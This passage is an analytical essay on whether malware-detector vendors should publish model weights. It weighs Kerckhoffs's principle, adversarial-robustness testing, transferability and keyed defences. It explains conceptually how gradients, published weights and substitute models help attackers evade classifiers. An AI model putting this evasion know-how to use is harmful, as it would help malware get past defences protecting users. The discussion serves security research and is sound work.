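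Fenaux and colleagues conclude that revealing only whether a model is defended can reduce its security. The effect is small and depends partly on the rules of the game. The defender in the Stackelberg game had to commit to one kind of model, so transparency could only harm the defender or make no difference. If the defender had instead announced the probability q and kept each choice secret, the attacker would have gained nothing, because both substitutes work equally well at that q. The defender could then publish the whole method and hide only the result of each random draw, which is close to what Kerckhoffs recommended.

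The result applies to malware only in a general way. An image attack can change any pixel slightly, whereas altered malware still has to run. The attacks also assume that the attacker can get similar training data, and vendors keep most of theirs private. Fenaux and colleagues left other kinds of data to future work. They also excluded attackers who have the weights, reasoning that most companies guard them closely. Their study therefore supports the claim that even a little information can help an attacker, but it doesn't measure how much harm publishing a detector's weights would do.

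### Privacy, copying and the transparency paradox

Publishing weights may also carry risks unrelated to evasion, such as revealing something about the training files. Chistyakov and Andreev warn that an attacker, usually one with full access to a model, may be able to learn whether a particular item was in its training data. Their examples are medical records and the photographs used to train a police face-recognition system. A vendor that trained its detector on customers' documents or in-house programs would have a similar problem, and malware authors might learn whether the vendor had already collected their work.

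Chistyakov and Andreev recommend keeping such models in the cloud and anonymising the training data. A vendor that wanted to publish could instead train a separate model without any private files. The risk of revealing training data was small for EMBER2024, because Joyce and colleagues had published the fingerprints and features of the training files anyway.

Competitors could also copy a published model without paying to collect and label millions of files. The Next Web's *Researchers were about to solve AI's black box problem* (2019) remarks that if the world can work out how a company's AI works, it can also do without the company. A vendor that could not recover its costs might spend less on its next model, which would eventually hurt customers. If several vendors used the same weights, malware that got past one product would be more likely to get past the others.

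These costs are real, but a vendor's lost sales do not in themselves weaken security. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises a 2006 article in which Swire separated security motives from competitive ones and argued that companies' incentives can lead them to disclose much more or much less than would be best for society. Park and Park say that vendors have every incentive to justify commercial secrecy on security grounds. Elastic was willing to accept copying, but only of its rules.

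The legal expert Andrew Burt discussed such drawbacks in "The AI Transparency Paradox", a *Harvard Business Review* article of December 2019. The paradox is that information that helps people understand and check a model can also help them attack it, and can create other risks for its owner. In the passages that The Next Web quotes, Burt says that transparency may still be worth achieving, but that companies should include its drawbacks in a broader risk assessment and use that assessment to decide who gets information about the model.

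*Is security through obscurity back?* (2019), a short reply by a developer of machine-learning models, read Burt's article as a case for security through obscurity. It accepted that transparency creates opportunities for hacking, but argued that attacks would continue without transparency and would be harder to defend against. This argument works better against total secrecy than against Burt's position, which was that companies should weigh the risks and control access.

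Burt also recommended that companies put their AI risk assessments under legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, so that they would look for problems instead of hiding them. The Next Web objected that this would replace a technical black box with a legal one. A detector vendor that followed this advice might learn more about its model's weaknesses without its customers learning anything about them.

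### What secrecy hides from customers

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding the design of a well-built system may make it harder to attack. They object to relying on secrecy because it can create a false sense of security and, in security specialists' experience, tends to lead to weaker systems. A vendor is under less pressure to fix a weakness its customers cannot see. Chistyakov and Andreev themselves advise people assessing a security product to ask how much it depends on outside data and model designs, but customers of a closed product must largely trust the vendor's answer.

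Park and Park go further and argue that secrecy can make successful attacks more likely. In their mathematical model, equally skilled "good" and "bad" hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Good hackers report what they find, and bad hackers exploit or sell it. Searching an open system is free, while searching a closed one has a cost k. If a hacker has a probability p of finding a flaw first and values it at v, the expected gain from searching the closed system is pv − k. Bad hackers tend to have a higher v, so they are more willing to pay k. Park and Park prove that the first person to find a flaw is therefore more likely to be a bad hacker if the system is closed.

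This comparison assumes that somebody finds a flaw. Secrecy might protect a system if it deterred every hacker, so Park and Park show that the result also holds for the overall chance that a bad hacker wins, provided there are enough hackers. If the number of hackers searching a closed system averages five, the chance that nobody searches it is below 0.7%. A popular antivirus product probably attracts at least that many.

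Other assumptions fit detectors less well. Park and Park assume that a good hacker's report leads to a repair, and do not model what happens after someone finds a flaw. They say their result should extend to repeated searches as the vendor fixes each flaw, but retraining a detector may open new gaps as it closes old ones. The proof also requires that at least some good hackers can examine an open system without effort. Finding the gaps in a published detector takes time and a large collection of files, although Park and Park expect open systems to be safer in practice even when examining them takes a little effort.

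Park and Park's definition of openness also includes welcoming outside researchers and paying them for their findings, which a vendor can do without publishing its weights. Hall and colleagues likewise say that their principles do not require disclosing every detail. Cofone and Strandberg (2026) argue that companies can justify much less secrecy about algorithms than people usually assume, because disclosure can be partial, staged or limited to certain audiences. A vendor could, for instance, publish its detector's error rates for different file types and show the weights only to an independent laboratory. Customers would then know more about where the product was weak, but so would attackers if the figures were detailed enough.

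## The case for assuming disclosure without publishing

A vendor can build and test its detector as though attackers already knew every detail, and still keep those details secret. The military-minded critics whom Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in 1975 took much the same view of computer security in general. On this reading, Kerckhoffs's principle applies to designing and testing a system and leaves open whether the owner should publish it.

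The cryptographer Bruce Schneier favoured publication, but he didn't think Kerckhoffs's principle required it. In a 2002 *Crypto-Gram* essay, reprinted by the news site LWN, he wrote that the principle "doesn't speak to actual publication", only to making security independent of secrecy. He favoured publication because a large community of cryptographers can now analyse a published cipher, which few people could have done in 1883.

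### Three separate claims

People who argue about openness often treat three different claims as one: that a system's security must not depend on secrecy, that testers must assume the attacker knows the system, and that the owner should reveal it.

Some simple notation helps to separate them. At a given false-positive rate, let F be the share of malware that gets past a detector when attackers know everything about it, and let S be the share that gets past when the vendor keeps what it can secret. Attackers can always ignore information they don't need, so, leaving aside any repairs that publication might lead to,

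S ≤ F

A detector's security does not depend on secrecy if the share of malware it misses stays within what the vendor and its customers can tolerate, even when attackers have full knowledge of the detector. The vendor can't establish this by testing against attackers who know little, because the share missed in that test may be well below the tolerable limit even if attackers with full knowledge could push it far above. Anyone who accepts that security must not depend on secrecy therefore has to accept that testers must use full knowledge of the detector.

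The same argument does not justify publication. Suppose T is 10%, F is 8% and S is 5%. The detector meets the requirement because it would still be good enough if everything leaked, but publishing the details would let through another three malicious files in every hundred. Someone who wants the vendor to publish has to show that the benefits, such as faster repairs or better-informed customers, outweigh that harm. If F were 60%, the detector would fail the requirement, and publishing it would do much more harm.

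Kerckhoffs wanted the army to choose only a method that its schools could teach openly. A vendor can meet a similar condition by building a detector that it could safely publish, whether or not it ever does.

### Testing against an attacker who knows everything

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that anyone testing a defence against inputs designed to fool a classifier should assume the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. Citing Kerckhoffs, they consider it unreasonable to expect a defence's algorithm to stay secret, even if the attacker has no direct access to the model. Under certain conditions, they allow the defender a small secret, comparable to a cryptographic key.

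Carlini and colleagues gave this advice after seeing researchers repeatedly propose defences that others soon broke, which they thought was largely due to poor testing. Trying existing attacks isn't enough, they say, because those were designed against earlier defences. Testers need to adapt their attacks to the defence they are testing, which they can do properly only if they know how it works. Carlini had co-written a 2017 paper that used attackers who were unaware of the defence, to show that some defences failed even then. He and his co-author later discouraged others from citing it to justify such easy tests.

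Ordinary testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker looks for failures on purpose. Similarly, a vendor that measures a high detection rate on unaltered malware learns little about how well its detector will cope with altered malware.

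An attacker who knows everything about a detector is still limited in what they can do. Carlini and colleagues want testers to state separately what the attacker is trying to do, knows and can change. An attacker who could rewrite the weights on a customer's computer would defeat any detector, so a test of evasion has to rule that out. Altered malware also has to keep working, which limits even an attacker with perfect knowledge of the model.

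Nicolas Papernot reached a similar conclusion in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018), which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principles to machine learning. He also co-wrote the advice on testing, so the two sources are not fully independent. In discussing the principle of "open design", he argued that secrecy gives only limited protection against motivated attackers. An insider may leak the model, someone may recover it from a device that runs it, or attackers may learn enough from its answers to build a substitute.

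These arguments, like Elastic's, are better reasons to test a detector on the assumption that attackers will have it than to publish it. Papernot did not measure how much work it takes to recover or copy a malware detector.

### Using secrecy without relying on it

Hall and colleagues object to relying on secrecy, which is what a designer does by leaving a gap because attackers are unlikely to find it. They don't object to every use of secrecy. A designer can build the best protections available and then add an obstacle by not describing them.

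The security researcher Steve Bellovin gives the example of the German Enigma machine. British codebreakers found it harder to attack because they did not know the wiring between its keyboard and its rotors, but they still broke it. Bellovin says designers may keep such secrets as long as they don't rely on them.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "work factor", supports this use of secrecy. It involves comparing the cost of getting round a protection with the attacker's resources. Papernot, following the computer scientist Butler Lampson, holds that no real system is perfectly secure and that defenders can only make attacks more expensive, while balancing the cost of protection against the cost of recovery. He suggests that attacks on intrusion detection systems may cost more if attackers have to keep up with changes to the features.

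A vendor can check whether it is relying on secrecy by asking what it would do if its weights leaked. Secrecy was its main protection if it would have to withdraw the product, but only an extra obstacle if it could carry on and retrain the model as planned.

Cryptographers also accept some secrecy around public designs. Hall and colleagues point out that companies often put publicly tested ciphers into larger systems whose designs they keep secret. They also describe a difficulty with AI that they think has no good parallel in security. If a developer publishes the measure that a model optimises, people may start to game it, making the model less useful. But people can't fully understand the model without seeing the measure, and Hall and colleagues still see important benefits in disclosing it. A vendor could partly resolve this conflict by showing the details to a few people who have no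 interest in evading the detector.

### Letting some people look

Security researchers already disclose flaws in stages. Someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, allows time for a fix and then tells the public. Hall and colleagues report wide support for this approach and for eventual publication in some form. Their account concerns individual flaws, but a vendor could also release whole models in stages, first to its own testers, then to selected outsiders and finally to everyone.

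An internal red team consists of the vendor's own staff who try to defeat the detector. If they have the features, weights and thresholds, they can run the tests that Carlini and colleagues recommend without telling attackers anything. However, this arrangement alone doesn't let outsiders verify anything. Even if the vendor publishes the results, customers have to take its word for them.

Kaspersky lets some outsiders examine its products at its Transparency Centers. It opened the first in Zurich in 2018 and now has 13. Government cybersecurity agencies, regulators and business customers can apply to review source code, software updates and detection rules, although the centres in Rome and Utrecht offered only an overview of the company's practices when they opened. Kaspersky refuses access to intelligence and law enforcement agencies that can carry out cyberattacks. It describes academics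 and independent security experts only as possible future visitors.

Visitors can also compile a product from its source code and compare the result with the version on sale, to verify that it is built from the same code they reviewed. An independent audit covering August 2025 to July 2026 confirmed that Kaspersky had effective safeguards against unauthorised changes to its antivirus databases.

Visitors learn much less about evasion from these checks. Kaspersky does not list the weights of its learned models, or tests of how well they resist altered malware, as open to review. Someone who reads a learned detector's source code without its weights can see how it calculates a score, but not which files it will miss. Kaspersky could extend the arrangement to cover the weights and these tests, but for now it mainly helps customers check that the software does nothing improper.

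Few vendors offer even this much, according to Kaspersky's account of *Transparency Review and Accountability in Cyber Security*, a study of 14 companies. The Tyrol Chamber of Commerce commissioned the study, but Kaspersky was promoting its own high score.

Vetted review also did not keep Kaspersky in the U.S. market. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Final Determination* (2024) banned the company from selling antivirus software there, reasoning that the Russian government could compel it to help with spying or sabotage. Kaspersky (2024) replied that it had proposed letting a trusted third party verify its products, and blamed the decision on geopolitics and "theoretical concerns". The department had found the company's proposed safeguards insufficient. Among other things, it feared that Kaspersky could withhold updates from chosen customers, which a reviewer could not prevent by inspecting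 the code beforehand.

The department said its concern was not how well the products detected malware, so its decision is poor evidence about whether vetted reviewers could judge a detector's resistance to evasion. The decision does illustrate a limit that such reviewers would also face, since they could vouch only for the versions they had seen. A vendor that retrained its model every month would need to have each new version tested.

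Publishing retired models would let anyone test them, after a delay. Researchers could check the vendor's past claims and study the kinds of malware each model missed, but they would learn less about its replacement. Carlini and colleagues warn that releasing a model other than the one tested is significantly less useful, because comparisons may not hold. The vendor would also have to show that the published model was the one it had used. It could do this by releasing a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights while the model was in service, which would let people verify the weights later without revealing them in advance.

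Papernot notes that different models often make many of the same errors, so the delay may not protect customers completely. Before deciding how long to wait, a vendor would need to test how many of the old model's mistakes the new one repeats.

### Whether outsiders can trust the result

Supporters of publication object that customers cannot check a private claim of robustness. Schneier (2003), in *Internet Shield*, made the general point using master-keyed locks. He thought many customers would have avoided these locks had they known how easily an intruder could make a master key. He wanted enough information to put pressure on vendors, and did not want locksmiths to be able to sell him a system they knew didn't work.

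An honest vendor may also be wrong. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, say that open analysis of ciphers has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the designers had not thought of. The record that Carlini and colleagues describe is perhaps more worrying for detector vendors, because most of the researchers whose defences failed had overestimated how well they worked, despite having full access to their own models. A red team with every detail of a detector could make the same mistake.

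Defenders of withholding can reply that customers need a trustworthy test result more than they need the weights. The vendor could give outside testers full access and publish their report. Hall and colleagues say that companies that hire outside auditors often promise in advance to publish the findings, which makes a bad result harder to hide. The report would have to state which version the testers attacked, what they assumed the attacker could do, how much malware got through and how many harmless files the detector flagged.

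These details would also make the claim easier to challenge. Carlini and colleagues point out that people often cannot test a claim of robustness that doesn't state its assumptions about the attacker. If the vendor stated them, customers without access to the weights could still show that the claim was false, by finding that malware altered within the stated limits got past the detector more often than the vendor had reported. Failing to find such malware would not prove the claim true, because testers without the weights might have missed it.

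The reply deals better with dishonesty than with error. A few auditors may overlook something that a hundred researchers would find, and auditors whom the vendor chooses and pays may not test the detector as hard as a rival would. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to release their code and the exact model they tested, so that anyone can repeat the work. They mention one review of published defences in which reviewers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them. Vetted auditors would avoid that delay, and a regulator or a group of customers, rather than the vendor, could choose them, but there would still be only a few auditors.

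On the other hand, the defences in these examples were research projects, so publishing them put no customers at risk. A vendor would have to weigh the value of extra testers against the additional malware that publication lets through, which is the difference between F and S. If the difference is large, a few vetted testers may be better, even though they will miss some flaws. If it is close to zero, the vendor has little security reason not to publish.

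## What a classifier's weights reveal that a cipher's design does not

Publishing a good cipher's design barely helps an attacker, so a cipher's equivalent of the difference between F and S is close to zero. Cipher designers try to ensure that nobody can tell a nearly correct guess at the key from a hopeless one. There is reason to expect a larger difference for a detector, because vendors train detectors to give similar files similar scores, and anyone who has the weights can see what raises or lowers a score.

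### How ciphers and authentication codes hide a near miss

Codebreakers could solve many old ciphers a piece at a time. A simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Trying whole keys one after another would take about 2 × 10²⁶ attempts on average. But a codebreaker can guess which letter stands for E, check the guess against how often that letter appears, and go on to the next letter. If each check ruled out half of the remaining keys, about 88 checks would be enough.

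Modern designers prevent this by mixing the key and the message so thoroughly that changing one bit of either changes about half the bits of the output. If the output is 128 bits long, a key with one wrong bit produces an output that differs from the correct one in about 64 places, and so does a key picked at random. A codebreaker who compared the two outputs with the correct one could not tell which key was nearly right.

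An authentication code is a closer parallel to a detector, because the check ends in a verdict. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the message. The recipient repeats the calculation with the same key and sees whether the tags match. Under NIST's standard for CMAC, an authentication code that uses a cipher such as AES, the check returns only "valid" or "invalid". An attacker who doesn't have the key and picks a 128-bit tag at random has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of success. The attacker can't learn from a failed attempt whether the tag was wrong in one bit or in seventy.

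Because attackers learn so little from failure, a designer can work out how many failures to allow. NIST gives the example of a system that retires its key before it has rejected more than 1,024 tags, and whose users accept a risk of about one in a million that it will accept a forgery. The number of bits in the tag must then be at least

log₂(2¹⁰ ÷ 2⁻²⁰) = 30

A vendor can't do this calculation for a detector because it doesn't know the chance that each attempt will succeed, and that chance may rise as the attacker learns from earlier attempts.

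In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) point out that cipher designers expect attackers to choose inputs and study the outputs, and aim mainly to stop them from recovering the key that way, whereas people who build neural networks aim mainly for accuracy. Cryptographers took decades to learn how to resist such attacks, so Carlini and his colleagues think it would be "deeply surprising" if neural networks resisted them by accident.

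They also say that an authentication code is an imperfect comparison. Its designer tries to make it impractical to find a second message with the same tag as the first, whereas a classifier has to give many different inputs the same answer. A malware detector, for example, must give millions of harmless programs the same verdict to be useful.

### What the gradient shows

A detector that recognised only the exact files in its training data would be little better than a list of fingerprints. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) explain in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* that people use machine learning to detect malware because it can also catch variants of known malware and some malware that nobody has seen before. This works only if files with similar features usually get similar scores, a kind of regularity that cipher designers work hard to remove.

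The gradient describes this regularity around a particular input. It is the rate at which the score changes as each input changes, and it has one number for each input. The number is positive if raising that input raises the score and negative if raising it lowers the score. A larger number, positive or negative, means a stronger effect. The simplest case is a linear score:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

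Here each x is an input, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. If xᵢ goes up by one and nothing else changes, the score changes by wᵢ:

∂f/∂xᵢ = wᵢ

The gradient of a linear score is its list of weights, so it is the same for every input. In a neural network the gradient differs between inputs, but anyone who has the weights can calculate it for any of them.

Take an abstract scoring rule with three inputs, weights of +3, +1 and −2, and a threshold of 4. The inputs (2, 1, 0) get a score of

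(3 × 2) + (1 × 1) + (−2 × 0) = 7

which is above the threshold. Anyone who has the weights also knows that each extra unit of the first input adds 3 to the score, each extra unit of the second adds 1, and each extra unit of the third takes away 2. An attacker who has just failed to guess a 128-bit tag knows nothing of the kind.

Some real detectors are linear. Demontis and colleagues studied one called Drebin, which can run on an Android phone and gives each feature a value of 1 if an app contains a certain item and 0 if it doesn't. Drebin can easily show users which features contributed most to its decision because each feature's contribution is its weight, but this also makes the weights informative to attackers.

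Like a malware detector, an authentication code is useless once an attacker has everything, including the key. The two differ in what their owners would have to publish for them to count as open.

| What an outsider has | Authentication code | Linear detector |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict | Whether the tag was valid, but not how close it was | Whether the score reached the threshold, but not by how much |
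| The design, without the key or weights | How to calculate a tag, but not the tag for any message | Which inputs count, but not how much or in which direction |
| Everything | The correct tag for any message | The effect of every input on the score |

Cryptographers who publish a cipher's design keep the key secret, but a vendor that publishes its detector's features, weights and threshold reveals everything that determines the classifier's verdict. The case for open ciphers therefore supports publishing a detector's architecture more directly than it supports publishing its weights.

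A thousand verdicts on similar inputs may also show an attacker roughly where a detector's threshold lies, whereas a thousand rejected tags reveal almost nothing about the next one. A product that displays its scores reveals more. Papernot and colleagues mention a hypothesis that attackers who can see a classifier's probabilities are only slightly weaker than those who have the whole model. If that is right, a vendor gains little by keeping its weights secret while showing customers a precise score.

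### Decision trees and feature lists

For many malware detectors, the gradient doesn't help an attacker. In *Pick Two*, a talk on malware detection, Demetrio calls groups of decision trees the most used models in the research literature. A tree's score stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold in one of its tests, and then the score jumps. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it doesn't show which way to change the features to evade detection.

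A published decision tree contains its tests and leaf values, so anyone can calculate exactly how any change in the features would affect the score. This includes the size of each jump in the score, which a gradient would not show.

Reading 500 trees is much harder than reading three weights, because the effect of one feature usually depends on several others. Demetrio says researchers don't really know what malware models have learned or which features matter, only that the models perform well. Unlike a customer who wants an explanation, an attacker only needs to know what the score would be, and can compute it exactly from the trees.

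A feature list reveals less than weights do. Someone who knew the three inputs to the rule in the example, but not their weights, would not know whether a particular input raised or lowered the score. An experienced analyst could guess some of a real detector's weights, because certain features are obviously suspicious, but would be less sure how several features combine.

A feature list helps an attacker more when combined with other information. Demontis and colleagues say that an attacker might know the training data, the features, the learning method and the trained weights, and that each further detail makes the attacker's estimate of the scoring function more reliable. An attacker who has the feature list and a large collection of labelled files can train their own model, and the public EMBER data sets supply labels and features for millions of files. A vendor that uses features like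 EMBER's may therefore help attackers more by publishing its list than a vendor whose features nobody else could calculate.

### The gap between features and working programs

An attacker who knows how a feature affects the score must still produce a program with that feature. Feature extraction turns a program into a list of numbers, and nobody can reliably reverse it. Many programs may share the same list, and some lists may not match any working program. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem and treats it as the main obstacle to applying gradient-based methods to real software.

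Features also depend on one another. EMBER2024 measures both a file's size and how often each byte value occurs, so a program of a different size will differ in at least two features. In the linear example, each weight gives the effect of changing one input while the others stay the same, but that may not be possible in real software. The changed program also has to keep doing what its maker wants. In image recognition, the inputs are pixels, and changing them slightly still produces a valid picture. NIST's taxonomy of attacks notes that methods developed for such inputs often give impossible results when applied to security data.

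The gap makes weights less useful to an attacker, although researchers disagree about how much. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) says that it makes attacks on malware detectors much harder than attacks in other fields. *PAD* (2023), which proposes a defence for malware detectors, reports preliminary experiments on one set of Android features in which these side effects did not noticeably weaken attacks. Both claims can be true, since an attack can be harder to carry out and still work, but a vendor could not safely assume that the gap would protect it if its weights leaked.

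The difficulty of turning features back into programs protects a vendor in a different way from a cipher. Cryptographers design a cipher to make attacks difficult and can estimate how much work an attack would take. The difficulty of recovering programs from features is a by-product of how software works. It varies from one feature to another, and nobody has shown that it will stay as great as it is now. It also does not protect against an attacker who ignores the features, works on whole programs and looks only at the verdicts. Keeping the weights secret does not help much against such an attacker either, because the attacker does not need them.

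### Transferability

Transferability is the tendency of an item that fools one model to fool other models trained for the same task. Papernot and colleagues note that it can occur even when the models learned from different data. *How to Train your Antivirus* says it also occurs with malware classifiers.

One explanation is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between the classes. NIST's taxonomy reports that several papers have found that the boundaries of different models intersect. It also lists two factors that affect how well attacks transfer, which are how vulnerable the target is to begin with and how complex the substitute model is. Malware detectors are more likely to resemble one another if their makers use similar features and collect many of the same files.

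If two armies use the same cipher machine with different keys, capturing one army's key does not help an enemy read the other's messages. In his 1991 survey, *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, Rivest explains that codebreakers normally look for the exact key because ciphers do not allow good approximations, whereas in machine learning an approximately correct answer is often enough. He also reports the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's remark that good cryptography supplies examples of functions that are hard to learn. A vendor can build a malware detector only because the difference between malware and harmless software is fairly easy to learn, and other people can learn it too.

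An attacker who has never seen a vendor's weights may get much of the same information from a similar model, as Papernot argued. Papernot and colleagues attacked two image classifiers that ran on other companies' servers. They did not have the models' weights or training data, but the classifiers misclassified 84.24% and 96% of the altered inputs. However, they had trained their substitute models on the classifiers' outputs, which a vendor could limit, and they did not have to keep a program working, as an attacker altering malware would.

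An attacker with the published weights would also not have to guess how closely a substitute matched the real model. In Fenaux and colleagues' image experiments, attackers generally did better when the two matched. Building a good substitute can be expensive too. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov point to the cost of collecting training data, training many trial versions to find the best settings, and doing the final training run. A criminal could save some of this money by starting from a public research model, but that model might differ from the vendor's in ways that matter.

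Transferability therefore reduces the harm a vendor would do by publishing its weights, especially when the available substitutes closely resemble its detector. A vendor that uses common features and public data would do less harm by publishing than one with unusual features and a large private collection of files, because attackers can already approximate its detector more closely.

It also means that one vendor's decision affects other vendors' customers. If a large company published its weights, attackers could use its model as a substitute for its competitors' detectors, and it would probably work better than a benchmark model. The company would have accepted that risk on behalf of its competitors' customers, and a calculation based only on its own F and S would leave them out.

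### Why a detector's errors don't depend on secrecy

Under NIST's standard, if a recipient checks a message's authentication tag and the result is "invalid", the message is "definitely not authentic", because a correct tag must match the result of the calculation. If the result is "valid", there is still a small chance that somebody guessed the tag. A malware detector can be wrong with either verdict, because whether a file is malicious depends on what the program does, and the detector only estimates that from the file's features.

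Rivest describes codebreaking as a form of learning, in which someone tries to identify an unknown function from examples of its inputs and outputs. On that description, a vendor training a detector is more like a codebreaker than a cipher designer, because it tries to work out the rule that separates malicious files from harmless ones using examples of both. Unlike a codebreaker who finds the key and can then read every message correctly, the vendor gets at best a good approximation of the rule.

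A detector can be highly accurate and still make serious errors. Papernot and colleagues explain that accuracy is an average over the kinds of input that people expect the model to receive, so rare kinds barely affect it. If a certain kind of file makes up one in 10,000 of the test files, a detector that misclassifies every file of that kind loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. In theory, a model could even score 100% while misclassifying many inputs that are not in the test set.

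These errors exist whether or not anyone outside the company has the weights, though publishing the weights makes the errors easier to find. Papernot and colleagues conclude that defences that leave an attacker with no useful gradient to follow fail against attackers who use a similar model, because the wrong predictions are still there.

Errors can also become more common without any leak. Rivest notes that machine learning researchers study targets that drift over time, whereas a cryptographic key changes all at once, when its users replace it. Malware drifts, so even a detector that nobody has studied or attacked will probably miss more each year as new kinds of malware appear, but a cipher does not get weaker because people start writing different messages.

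A cipher's security can rest on a secret because the intended readers of a message have the secret and everyone else does not. Whether a file is malicious does not depend on any secret the vendor holds. A vendor could add a secret to its classifier, and *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018) proposes one that applies a secret transformation to its inputs, but such a secret could at best make the classifier's errors harder to find.

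## Whether a malware detector can have a secret key

If some part of a detector could do the job of a cipher's key, the vendor could publish everything else, as Kerckhoffs intended. Since 2008, several research groups have cited his principle when proposing classifiers with such a key, although most tested theirs on images.

### Two conditions for an acceptable secret

Carlini and colleagues say that anyone who keeps part of a defence secret should justify doing so, and that an acceptable secret generally meets at least two conditions. The defender must be able to efficiently generate a replacement if the secret leaks, and an attacker who can query the system must not be able to learn anything about the secret from the answers.

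Random numbers that a classifier draws afresh for each input meet both conditions. The attacker may know how the classifier draws them, but not which ones will come next. Carlini and colleagues' example of a bad secret is a fixed list of random numbers that the defender adds to a network's output. An attacker who knows what the network would normally output can find the list by subtraction.

Besides meeting both conditions, the secret has to make evasion much harder for an attacker who doesn't have it. If a vendor drew a random number for every release and never used it, the number would be easy to replace and impossible to extract, but it wouldn't make evasion any harder.

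### The ordinary parts of a detector

Training data fails the first condition because a vendor whose collection leaked could not quickly gather another. Joyce and colleagues' training files for EMBER2024, for example, covered 52 weeks. Other people can also collect much of the same malware, and attackers wrote it.

A vendor can replace a detector's weights by retraining it, but every verdict reveals a little about its weights, and an attacker who collects enough verdicts can train a similar model. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) describes an image classifier whose secret key is kept separate from its weights in case attackers steal the weights.

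A random seed looks more like a key. It is a short number from which a computer generates all the random choices it makes in training, and a new one is easy to generate. But a new seed has no effect until the vendor retrains the model, and the new model may have the old one's weaknesses. In *Sitatapatra*, Shumailov, Gao and colleagues (2019) compared pairs of image classifiers with the same design but different random starting weights. In one test, the first classifier got only 2.03% of the altered images right and the second got 10.47% right. The second therefore misclassified at least 89% of the images that the first got wrong. With a different attack and network, the second classifier got 88.20% right. A new seed sometimes helps a lot, but a vendor couldn't rely on it.

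A vendor could also keep secret which features its detector uses. EMBER2024's 2,568 features have 2²⁵⁶⁸ possible subsets, far more than the 2¹²⁸ possible keys of AES-128. However, two subsets that share most of their features will usually produce similar detectors, whereas two AES keys that differ in one bit produce unrelated outputs. An attacker would therefore face far fewer meaningfully different detectors than there are subsets. Leaving out useful features also reduces accuracy, and changing the subset requires retraining.

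Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, hide information about features for another reason. They accept that a simple classifier with fewer features is easier to evade. But an attacker who evades it learns less about what legitimate inputs look like, so the defender can more easily notice the attacks and retrain. This hidden information is more like Swire's hidden camera than a key, because it helps the defender catch an attack that has already got past the classifier.

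The remaining candidate is a secret transformation of the input, controlled by a key and applied before classification. Most proposals that cite Kerckhoffs either do this or hide something inside the network.

### Keyed intrusion detection

Mrdovic and Perunicic (2008) proposed a key for a system that looks for attacks in network traffic. Their detector splits incoming web traffic into "words", which are runs of bytes between separator characters, and remembers every word it finds in normal traffic. It then scores each new packet of data by the share of its words that it has never seen:

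score = new words ÷ all words

This method can be public, but the set of separators, which determines where each word begins and ends, stays secret. A site can choose its own set and train the detector on its own traffic.

Mrdovic and Perunicic tested the detector on a week of normal traffic to their department's web servers, on two scanning tools and on 15 attacks. With separators suited to web traffic, most normal packets scored below 10%, one scored 64%, and no attack packet scored below 55%. With two random sets of separators, the lowest scores for attack packets were 55% and 56%. The key therefore did little harm to detection, at least on this small set of attacks. They offered only a simplified example to show that the key would stop someone trying to evade the detector.

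Choosing 20 separators from 119 candidate characters gives about 2 × 10²² possible keys. That is too many to try one by one, but an attacker may not have to. The simple substitution cipher has even more keys, and codebreakers solve it a piece at a time. In a fuller system from 2010, called KIDS, both the learned model and the score depended on the key. Other researchers later reported that an attacker who could query KIDS could recover its key, so it failed the second condition.

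### Scrambling the input

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy defend an ordinary image classifier by using a secret key to reorder the pixels of every image in the same way. The classifier trains and runs only on reordered images. The attacker may know the design, have the training data and see the classifier's answers, but doesn't have the key.

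On handwritten digits, attacks that made ordinary classifiers wrong on 92% to 100% of images made the keyed ones wrong on 9% to 18%. On pictures of clothing, the key lowered error rates under attack from 61–100% to 12–28%. But it also raised one classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures of clothing from 7.5% to 11.5%.

Taran and colleagues used 1,000 test images from each collection and appear to have prepared the altered images on ordinary classifiers, without adapting the attack to the secret step. Their results are therefore weak evidence about an attacker who knows how the defence works and lacks only the key. Taran and colleagues also assume that the classifier runs on a protected server or a special chip, because anyone who could see the reordered image could easily work out the key. An antivirus product that reordered its input on customers' computers would have to store the key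 there, and some customers may be attackers.

AprilPyone and Kiya say that this method loses a lot of accuracy on larger image collections because it destroys the picture's spatial arrangement. They instead scramble pixels only within small blocks. Their best classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images, got 92.30% of unaltered images right and 91.48% right under one attack. An undefended classifier got 95.45% of unaltered images right. The attacker had the weights and the method but had to make up a key.

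AprilPyone and Kiya apply Carlini and colleagues' two conditions to their key. They say that the defender can replace the key by retraining the model, and that nobody can extract it from the model or the training data. However, they assume that the attacker never sees the answers the model gives with the correct key, which leaves the second condition untested. That assumption doesn't hold for an antivirus product, because it reveals a verdict whenever it blocks a file.

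Reordering the features with a secret key would not protect many malware detectors, because they use decision trees. A decision tree tests one feature at a time and doesn't depend on the order of the features. If a vendor shuffled EMBER2024's 2,568 features and retrained the trees, the new trees would make essentially the same tests under different labels and give each file the same score. Changing the key often wouldn't make evasion any harder. A useful transformation would have to combine features or discard information, which might make the detector less accurate.

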